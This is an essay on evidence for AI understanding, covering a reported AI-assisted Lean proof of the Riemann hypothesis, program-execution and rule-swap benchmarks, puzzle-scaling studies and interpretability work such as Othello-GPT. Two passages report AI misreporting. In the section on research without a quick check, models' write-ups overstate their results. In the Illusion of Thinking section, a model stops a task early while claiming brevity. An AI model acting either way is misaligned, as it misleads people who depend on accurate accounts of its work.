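The estimate can therefore never be wrong by much more than the square root of x. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Checking examples could never have proved the hypothesis, because a single exception among larger numbers would make it false.

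The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. A computer can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it contains, so the communities first had to make sure that the statement was right. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate programs confirmed that the new proof established exactly that version.

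Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this kind of checking is much stricter than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

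A person could still have done the difficult thinking. Alpöge describes working with two ideas he had already seen work together in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to a setting where they might prove the hypothesis. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

One part of the argument descends from a method that Stepanov used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, the method constructs a polynomial that is zero at each of them several times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then

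N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d ÷ m

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The repeats make the limit much tighter, but they are hard to reproduce for whole numbers, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this line would be enough to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

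That suggestion is good evidence that Claude could connect a technical tool with the job it had to do in the argument. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the area the theta lifts come from, so unlike Clever Hans's questioner, he couldn't have given away technical details he didn't know. But he chose the overall strategy, and nobody knows whether Claude would have chosen it alone. The account is also short, and its author works for the company that makes Claude. It includes a few of Claude's best suggestions but not the number of bad ones that came with them.

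### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

Claude couldn't have memorized the whole proof, but it had probably read about most of the ingredients. Mathematicians who have studied AI proofs therefore ask how much was new. They have had longer to study an earlier OpenAI result from the October release, on the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". This weaker statement allows an error as large as a constant times x^θ, for some fixed θ below 1, while the full hypothesis limits the error to roughly x^½. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

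Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that the AI's proof relied on hidden connections between existing ones, including techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

The full proof may be similar. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29 percent. These figures are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and the sorting relied on file and result names, but they agree with what mathematicians have said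 about the breadth of AI proofs.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Claude can't have tried every possible argument, though. A later version of the proof has about 76,000 lines, and even with only two choices per line there would be 2^76,000, or about 10^22,878, possible proofs, far too many to search. Claude needed some way of telling which directions were promising, which is a large part of what people mean when they say that a mathematician understands a field.

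The lack of new concepts is a weak objection to the claim that the models understand mathematics. Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections", and the models found connections that human experts had missed. According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Finding the right connection would be a major achievement for a person too. The lack of new concepts is a stronger objection to the claim that models can do everything mathematicians do, since mathematicians also invent concepts that others use for decades.

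### Proving a theorem without grasping why it is true

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. Formal checking has changed this. A system could propose a step, and try another if Lean rejected it, until it had a complete proof that it didn't understand as a whole. Lean would then be helping to find the proof as well as checking it. Similarly, someone can get out of a maze by backing out of each dead end, without being able to draw a map.

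Claude's suggestion about √X doesn't look like the result of blind correction, but it covers only one point in a very long argument. Alpöge says that Claude also wrote an account in ordinary mathematical language that was too long and unreadable to publish. Its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted to making the account long as a joke, so it may not mean that Claude couldn't tell what mattered. The account had about 60,000 pages, not the 250,000 he had mentioned.

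A better sign is how quickly the proof became shorter. Rubinstein describes a version that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on November 25. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of checks. Replacing many separate cases with one general argument would be evidence of the inner organization that Beckmann and Queloz describe, but deleting repetition, of which there was probably a lot, would be much weaker evidence. People also helped shorten the proof, so it isn't clear how much Claude contributed.

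Mathematicians don't yet fully understand the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* divides the proof into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it reduces the main estimate to thirteen assumptions without proving any of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves out the proof of a key arithmetic bound.

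Buzzard's remark is about people's understanding, and their failure to follow the proof doesn't show that Claude failed to follow it too. But Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't show that Claude understands why the theorem is true, because Lean would accept the same proof however Claude had found it.

Mathematicians could test whether Claude understands the ideas by asking which parts of the argument are essential. They could remove an assumption and ask which step fails first, or describe a related function for which the hypothesis is false and ask why the proof doesn't apply to it. Lean could check many of the answers. A model that had reached the proof only through local corrections would probably do badly unless the questions were in its training text.

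The proof does provide one piece of evidence of a general procedure. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for an infinite family of related functions, so the argument can't depend on a peculiarity of the function Riemann studied. Alpöge writes that the method extended easily, although he was still guiding the work.

### Research without a quick check

Models have done worse at some research that has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems and compared the results with a recent human-designed method that the models hadn't seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

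Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Lean's checker rejects an invalid proof even if the model claims success. A research report takes more work to check, so a confident summary can mislead a reader who doesn't repeat the experiments.

Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are less useful for judging whether models could have invented it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

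These findings make it harder to treat the Riemann proof as a sign of equal ability in all research, but they don't show that models lack understanding of AI training. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and a fair human baseline would also count the researchers who tried to improve training and failed. The models also differed. The October proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and Alpöge had guided Claude for weeks.

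The difference may partly come from the tasks. A mathematician can often find out quickly whether a step is valid, and a model can practice on millions of problems with answers that a program can check. An experiment on training a model takes longer, and a small improvement might be due to chance. A researcher also has to decide which result would be worth having. If models are much better where they get quick and definite feedback, their success with proofs is weaker evidence of what they can do without it.

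### Physics from the books of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI system can create a new scientific theory. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), developers would train the system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the bending of space and time by matter and energy.

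The date would exclude the most obvious form of memorization, since no description of the finished theory existed yet. Much of the material for the theory was already available. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

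In 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, about half of what general relativity predicts. A system that repeated sources from that year would give this smaller figure. If it instead derived the larger one and explained Mercury's orbit with the same equations, it would have gone beyond its sources. Physicists could then check whether the rest of the theory was consistent.

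The test would be difficult to run fairly. Far less text existed by 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail because it had never learned to reason well. Developers might also include a later textbook by accident. They would have to train the system to answer questions and carry out tasks without using examples that give away modern physics. Even asking it to replace Newton's theory of gravity with one based on curved space would reveal much of the answer.

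Failure would show little about whether the system understood the physics of its day, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Success without guidance would be strong evidence that it could form a new theory by itself. A skeptic could still call the theory a synthesis of known ideas, since the geometry was decades old, but the same objection would apply to Einstein's work.

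## Experiments that vary a problem to see whether success survives

Hassabis's test would keep the answer out of the training text by leaving out more than a century of writing. A much easier test is to change part of a problem that a model already solves and see whether the model still succeeds. Oskar Pfungst did something similar with Clever Hans. The horse could answer questions from strangers as well as from his owner, but he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Those failures showed that he had been relying on visible cues from the questioner. Melanie Mitchell argues in the Quanta Magazine episode that researchers can study AI by adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

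Someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it after a change that doesn't affect the method, such as new numbers or names. They should also be able to follow a changed rule once they know about it. A good chess player who learns that knights now move like bishops may play badly, but shouldn't keep moving them in an L. A model that had only memorized answers, or relied on a surface cue, would probably fail in both cases.

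### New inputs for old programs

CRUXEval is a public 2024 collection of short programs. A model has to predict each program's output for a given input without running the program. In one sample question, the program adds "a" to the end of any text it receives, so "x9j" becomes "x9ja". Anyone who understands that program can predict its output for any other text.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, made ten new inputs for each of 684 programs and ran the programs to get the right answers. They also rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one, and renamed the variables using names from unrelated software. These are the scores of the three strongest of the 14 models, in percent:

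| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original inputs | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Programs with every input right | 56.1 | 82.8 | 97.2 |
| Rewritten programs | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| Renamed variables | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Original inputs, different instructions | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |

The share of programs with every input right is a stricter measure than the average. Spiess and colleagues define it as

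PSR = (1 ÷ |P|) × Σₚ Πᵢ 1[f(p, xᵢ) = yᵢ]

P is the set of programs, f(p, xᵢ) is the model's prediction for program p and input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the true output. The bracket is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The product of the brackets for a program is 1 only if every prediction for that program is right, so a single mistake makes it 0.

GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for 56 percent of the programs, far more than it would have if its mistakes had been spread at random. If the model had an independent 79.6 percent chance on each input, it would get all ten right for only 0.796^10, or about 10 percent, of the programs. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain programs. On the 44 percent of programs where it made at least one mistake, it got only slightly more than half of the new inputs right.

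Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, did much better than GPT-5.2, a newer flagship. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting, or learning particular examples too closely. A simpler explanation is that Nano was reasoning and GPT-5.2 wasn't. The researchers left all three models on their default settings. GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Models older than GPT-5.1, including Nano, default to "medium", according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, and Gemini 3 defaults to "high", according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The instructions also told the models to output only the answer, so GPT-5.2 probably had to predict each result without writing out any steps.

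Nobody has tested this explanation, and it does not account for how GPT-5.2 got 99 percent of the original questions right if it was answering without reasoning first. Its score fell to between 75 and 80 percent whether the researchers changed the inputs, the programs, the names or the instructions. With different instructions, it did no better on the original inputs than on the new ones. One would expect these results if GPT-5.2 had memorized many of the published questions together with the text around them, and could work out about three quarters of the answers by itself. Rerunning the test with reasoning turned on would show how much of the drop comes from the reasoning setting.

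The experiment is therefore good evidence that a score on a public test can overstate a model's ability, but it shows little about what GPT-5.2 can do when it reasons. Gemini 3 Pro got nearly all of the altered questions right, which shows that they weren't unfair.

Some of the new inputs made the program crash, for example by asking for the fifth item in a list of three. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15 percent of the time. Most of the failures came from the original instructions, which asked for an output value and didn't mention errors. After Spiess and colleagues added a sentence and an example about errors, GPT-5.2 got 81 percent right, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 49 to 98 percent.

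Models can do worse on a program when its names are changed, even though the names don't affect what the program does. In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o recognized a program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names. After the researchers replaced them with meaningless ones, GPT-4o described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because people also use names to work out what a program is for. More surprisingly, renaming also lowered scores for predicting a program's output, from 85.4 to 71.2 percent on a collection of competition problems. Le and colleagues think the original names had helped models recall memorized patterns. Some of the drop could also come from the difficulty of keeping track of confusingly named variables, which people would have too.

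Larger programs cause other problems. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) altered the inputs to tests from real software projects, some with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and reran the projects to get the new correct answers. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when an answer depended on combining information from many places or following more than about 100 steps. Evidently, a model can handle new inputs in a ten-line program and still fail on a long one.

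### When "+" means subtraction

New inputs test whether a model can carry on with a familiar procedure. Changing the rules is harder on a memorizing model, because what it has memorized now leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the instructions for a made-up programming language define "+" as subtraction, and the program is

```
a = 10
b = a + 3
c = b + 2
```

| Way of answering | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- |
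| From habit | 13 | 15 |
| From the rule | 7 | 5 |

A wrong answer can show where a model failed to apply the rule. A model that applied the rule to b but then reverted to its usual method would give 9 for c, while one that used its usual method for b and then applied the rule would give 11.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench around this idea. They gave models short programs in a simplified version of the language C, along with a complete set of formal rules. In this notation, the rule for "+" in the example would be

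⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ − v₂

The symbol σ stands for the current values of the variables. The researchers swapped other pairs of symbols too, such as "<" and ">". In a separate version, they replaced the familiar symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that is rare in models' training data.

The eleven models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the newest were from 2025. These are some of their scores for predicting the final values of the variables in programs written by people, in percent:

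| Model | Usual rules | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason in steps | 77 | 2 | 48 |

Most of the weaker models did far better when a strange letter meant addition than when a minus sign did, so they could apply written rules, but the old meaning of the minus sign was getting in the way. Nearly all the models could also match the rules to plain descriptions of them, so the formal notation wasn't the main obstacle. Notation did affect QwQ, however. It got 71 percent right instead of 7 when the researchers wrote the same swapped rules in a different formal style, so the lower score can't be the limit of what it could do with swapped symbols.

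Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost perfectly, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. It did much worse on randomly generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, getting 69 percent right under the usual rules and between 26 and 39 percent with swapped symbols, depending on the notation. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a record of every rule used at every step, no model got more than 35 percent right, even on the short programs. They didn't report how people would do, but a person working without paper would probably lose track of an 800-line program too, even under the usual rules.

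*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a less demanding test called PrEx. A model only has to predict whether a program will run and, if not, which rule it breaks. The errors are simple, such as dividing by zero. The test covers models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families whose weights anyone can download, but not the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

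One of the best, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and extra training from DeepSeek, scored 99 percent on human-written programs under the usual rules, 77 percent with swapped symbols and 98 percent with new ones. But across all the models, new symbols did more harm than swapped ones, with a median drop of 32 points against 19. The opposite happened in PLSemanticsBench, probably because the swap here didn't change most of the symbols that matter for these errors, such as the remainder sign and the keywords "break" and "continue", which are errors outside a loop. A model that ignored the swap could therefore often still get the right answer, while a model facing new symbols had to look up what they meant. The swap did exchange the multiplication and division signs, and the models got worse at spotting division by zero.

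Marinov and colleagues also mark strictly. For a five-line program that tried to find the remainder after dividing by zero, the Qwen model named the error correctly but got no credit because it cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. A clerk who made that mistake would need to be more careful with numbers, but nobody would say the clerk didn't understand the problem with dividing by zero.

### How people cope with changes

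Unlike these programming studies, a 2024 study of letter puzzles by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gives scores for people. They asked, for example, what "i j k l" should change to if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. They then shuffled the alphabet, showed the new order and asked the same kind of question. People did about as well as before. GPT-4 and two older models did worse than people with the normal alphabet, and the gap widened with the shuffled ones.

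Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models' difficulty was counting places in an unfamiliar alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it could solve the altered puzzles. This help seems fair, since a person taking the test could run a finger along the printed alphabet. The original result still showed that GPT-4 by itself relied on the familiar order more than people did.

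People are less flexible in other tasks. In the Wason selection task, people have to choose which two-sided cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version in which the rule was that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. None of the 40 students chose the right cards. In another version, the cards described people in a bar, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students solved this version, although the two problems have the same logical form.

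Griggs and Cox's students could reason about "if" and "then" with familiar material, but not with unfamiliar material such as letters. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues later found that language models show similar effects, doing better when the content of a problem agrees with their prior knowledge. So a drop in score after a change of content isn't peculiar to machines, and it doesn't prove that the ability was never there, in models or in students.

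### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also keep the rules of a puzzle and make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed study from Apple, because they distrusted scores on published mathematics exams. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a contest for American school students, than on the 2024 edition. The students who took the contest did better in 2025, which suggests that the newer questions weren't harder, so the models may have seen the older ones in training.

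The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move.

On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning, and that current methods might be running into fundamental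 barriers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, pointed out a serious mistake. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Some of the puzzles in the study had no solution, but the researchers counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition. With N pairs and a boat that holds k people, the puzzle has a solution only if

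k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, and the Apple researchers had tested six or more.

This mistake invalidates the results for the larger river crossings, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and a two-person boat. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the model usually went wrong after about four. Yet it solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, which takes 31 moves. This contrast is more troubling than the collapse on large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise. If so, the model's success depended on the puzzle having appeared in its training data.

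Lawsen also argued that the models had been running out of space. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes

10 × (2¹³ − 1) = 81,910 tokens

which is more than the 64,000 that most of the models could write. But most of the models failed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In another person's attempt to repeat the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued but it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

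Small slips could also account for much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time will complete 31 moves about 86 percent of the time, 255 moves about 28 percent of the time, and 1,023 moves less than 1 percent of the time, even though it is no worse at any single move. Slips would also explain why the procedure didn't help, since knowing what to do doesn't prevent them. They don't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

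Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the list of 32,767 moves. The models made only a few attempts, but nearly all were correct. This shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have memorized it, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks. A more informative test would add an unusual rule, such as a peg that can never hold more than three disks, and require a program that solves the new version or reports that it is impossible.

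The study did not test people on these puzzles. Most adults who know how the Tower of Hanoi works would probably make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and many would refuse to try. Anyone who had to do it would use real disks or a computer.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In all these tests, the researchers checked whether the answer was right, but a model can get the right answer to a new problem by using a rule the tester didn't have in mind. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using puzzles made of small colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles depend on simple ideas such as "inside", "on top of" and "same shape". The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as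 the finished grid.

When the models received the grids as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did. But their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did and relied more on surface features. For instance, if the text uses numbers to represent colors, a solver might notice that the object to keep always has the highest number. That rule fits the examples, but it means nothing to someone looking at a picture and would fail if the colors changed.

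When the models received pictures instead, they produced far fewer correct grids, but they often stated the right rule and failed to apply it. Counting correct grids therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and underestimated it with pictures. Stated rules are imperfect evidence too, because a model may state a rule it didn't use, just as the shoppers who chose stockings by their position gave other reasons.

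*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mismatch, in which a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled in a missing word in a poem with one that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't. The models in the study defined concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time but often failed to recognize or produce examples of them.

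Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams designed for people work only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions are a weaker test of their understanding. This is a good reason not to accept a definition as proof that a model understands a concept. But people can also state an idea without fully understanding it, as most of the physics students that Hestenes described did with Newton's third law. The students' mistakes followed a pattern that teachers recognized, while GPT-4o's failure to use a rhyme it could identify is harder to imagine in a person.

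### Easy questions asked more than once

The most recent of these tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026), uses questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions were built from ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. When models got credit only for being right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the same five averaged 86 percent.

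Occasional lapses across many questions could produce a gap of this size, even if there were few questions the models could never answer. A model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each of five independent tries would get all five right about 86 percent of the time. People lapse too, so their score on a single try shouldn't be compared with the models' score on the stricter measure. For a fair comparison, people would have to answer the same variants, preferably on different days.

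Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. These mistakes are better evidence of how well the models see than of how well they think, since someone with poor eyesight may understand a diagram perfectly once somebody describes it. But a model that misreads pictures can't reliably find the red button on a dishwasher, and users who depend on its answer won't care whether poor vision or poor reasoning caused the error.

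Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. The proofs show that the best models of 2026 have a very high ceiling. But reliable ability also depends on the floor, which was still noticeably lower on these easy questions.

### What failure and success are evidence of

A model's score can fall for reasons other than a lack of ability. GPT-5.2's failure to predict crashes came mostly from the instructions, and some of the puzzles that the Apple study's models failed had no solution. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester has to check that the problem is solvable, that the instructions make clear what kind of answer to give, and that the model was allowed to reason. The tester should then compare the model fairly with people, who also do worse with unfamiliar material.

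The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative than the size of the drop in its score. If a model answers 15 in the program where "+" means subtraction, it has probably added out of habit, while an answer of 6 would more likely be an arithmetic slip. The low scores with swapped symbols are convincing evidence of habit because the same models did much better with symbols they had no habits about.

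A single clear success can refute the claim that models in general can't do something, but a failure is evidence only about the model that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with swapped symbols show that a language model can follow rules that contradict its training text, at least in short programs. The failures of ten other models don't weaken that conclusion, but they do show that nobody should assume a model has the ability without testing it.

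This is also why general conclusions from failures have aged badly. When told to reason in steps, the four ordinary models in Thimmaiah and colleagues' study, all from 2024, got at most 8 percent right with swapped symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, got 97 or 98 percent. By the time the study appeared at a conference in 2026, its newest models were out of date. The suggestion that reasoning models were running into fundamental barriers dates from June 2025. Seventeen months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that mistakes in long lists were a poor guide to what these systems could achieve, though not that a model can now list 1,023 moves without a mistake. Claude had a proof checker and a mathematician to help it, and the Apple researchers allowed neither.

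Passing an altered test rules out only the shortcuts that the alteration would have broken. A model that handles new inputs may still depend on familiar names, and one that handles new names may still depend on the usual meaning of "+". Confidence should therefore grow with the variety of changes a model can handle. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 95 percent across new inputs, rewritten programs and new names, and together those scores are much better evidence than any one of them would be.

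Published alterations also lose their value, because later models may learn from them. For example, the trick of writing subtraction as "+" is now public, along with a set of answers. A tester can avoid this problem by using a program to generate new rules for each test and compute the answers, so that no model could have seen them before.

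## What has been found inside the models

Researchers can rule out memorized answers by generating new rules for each test, but even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model got it. The most direct evidence about a model's inner organization comes from studying its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a text. Researchers can record every activation, change any of them and run the same text again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

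### Probes, interventions and circuits

In each layer of a model, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether that list contains the information that a passage is about cats. They run thousands of passages through the model, label each one "cat" or "not cat", and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

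score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "not cat". If there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, then activations of 3 and 1 give a score of 4, and activations of 1 and 2 give −1. If the activations are pictured as a point in space, w is a direction, and the score rises as the point moves in that direction. After training the probe, the researchers check it on new passages.

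An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it. Anyone could work out patients' star signs from the birth dates in a hospital's records, but the doctors don't use star signs to choose treatments. A powerful probe can also learn to compute the answer from simpler information, so researchers often compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the activations of an untrained network.

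To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. One way is to push the activations in the direction a probe has found:

x′ = x + αd

The direction is d, and α sets the strength of the push. If pushing toward "dog" makes the model write about kennels instead of litter boxes, the direction affects what the model writes. The change should also match the researchers' prediction, since a large enough push in any direction will disrupt the output.

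Researchers can also try to trace a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized that answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

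*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the tracing method. The method builds a replacement model by swapping some of the original network for parts that people can label more easily, then maps how those parts affect one another. Because the map describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing activity inside the original. Here the map included a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain.

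### Othello-GPT

The best-known early result of this kind comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

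In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C5" and "E3", with no rules, no mention of a board and no indication that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02 percent, so it couldn't have been repeating stored games.

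The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. These probes were nonlinear, meaning they were small neural networks themselves, so they could have computed part of the board state rather than just reading it from the activations.

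The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations to flip the color of one disc in the probe's output, then compared Othello-GPT's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Across 1,000 altered boards that can never occur in a legal game, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT could not have taken the right moves for impossible boards from stored games, so it was using a representation of the board to choose its moves.

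*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white had been right only about 75 percent of the time, but those trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's were right up to 99.6 percent of the time.

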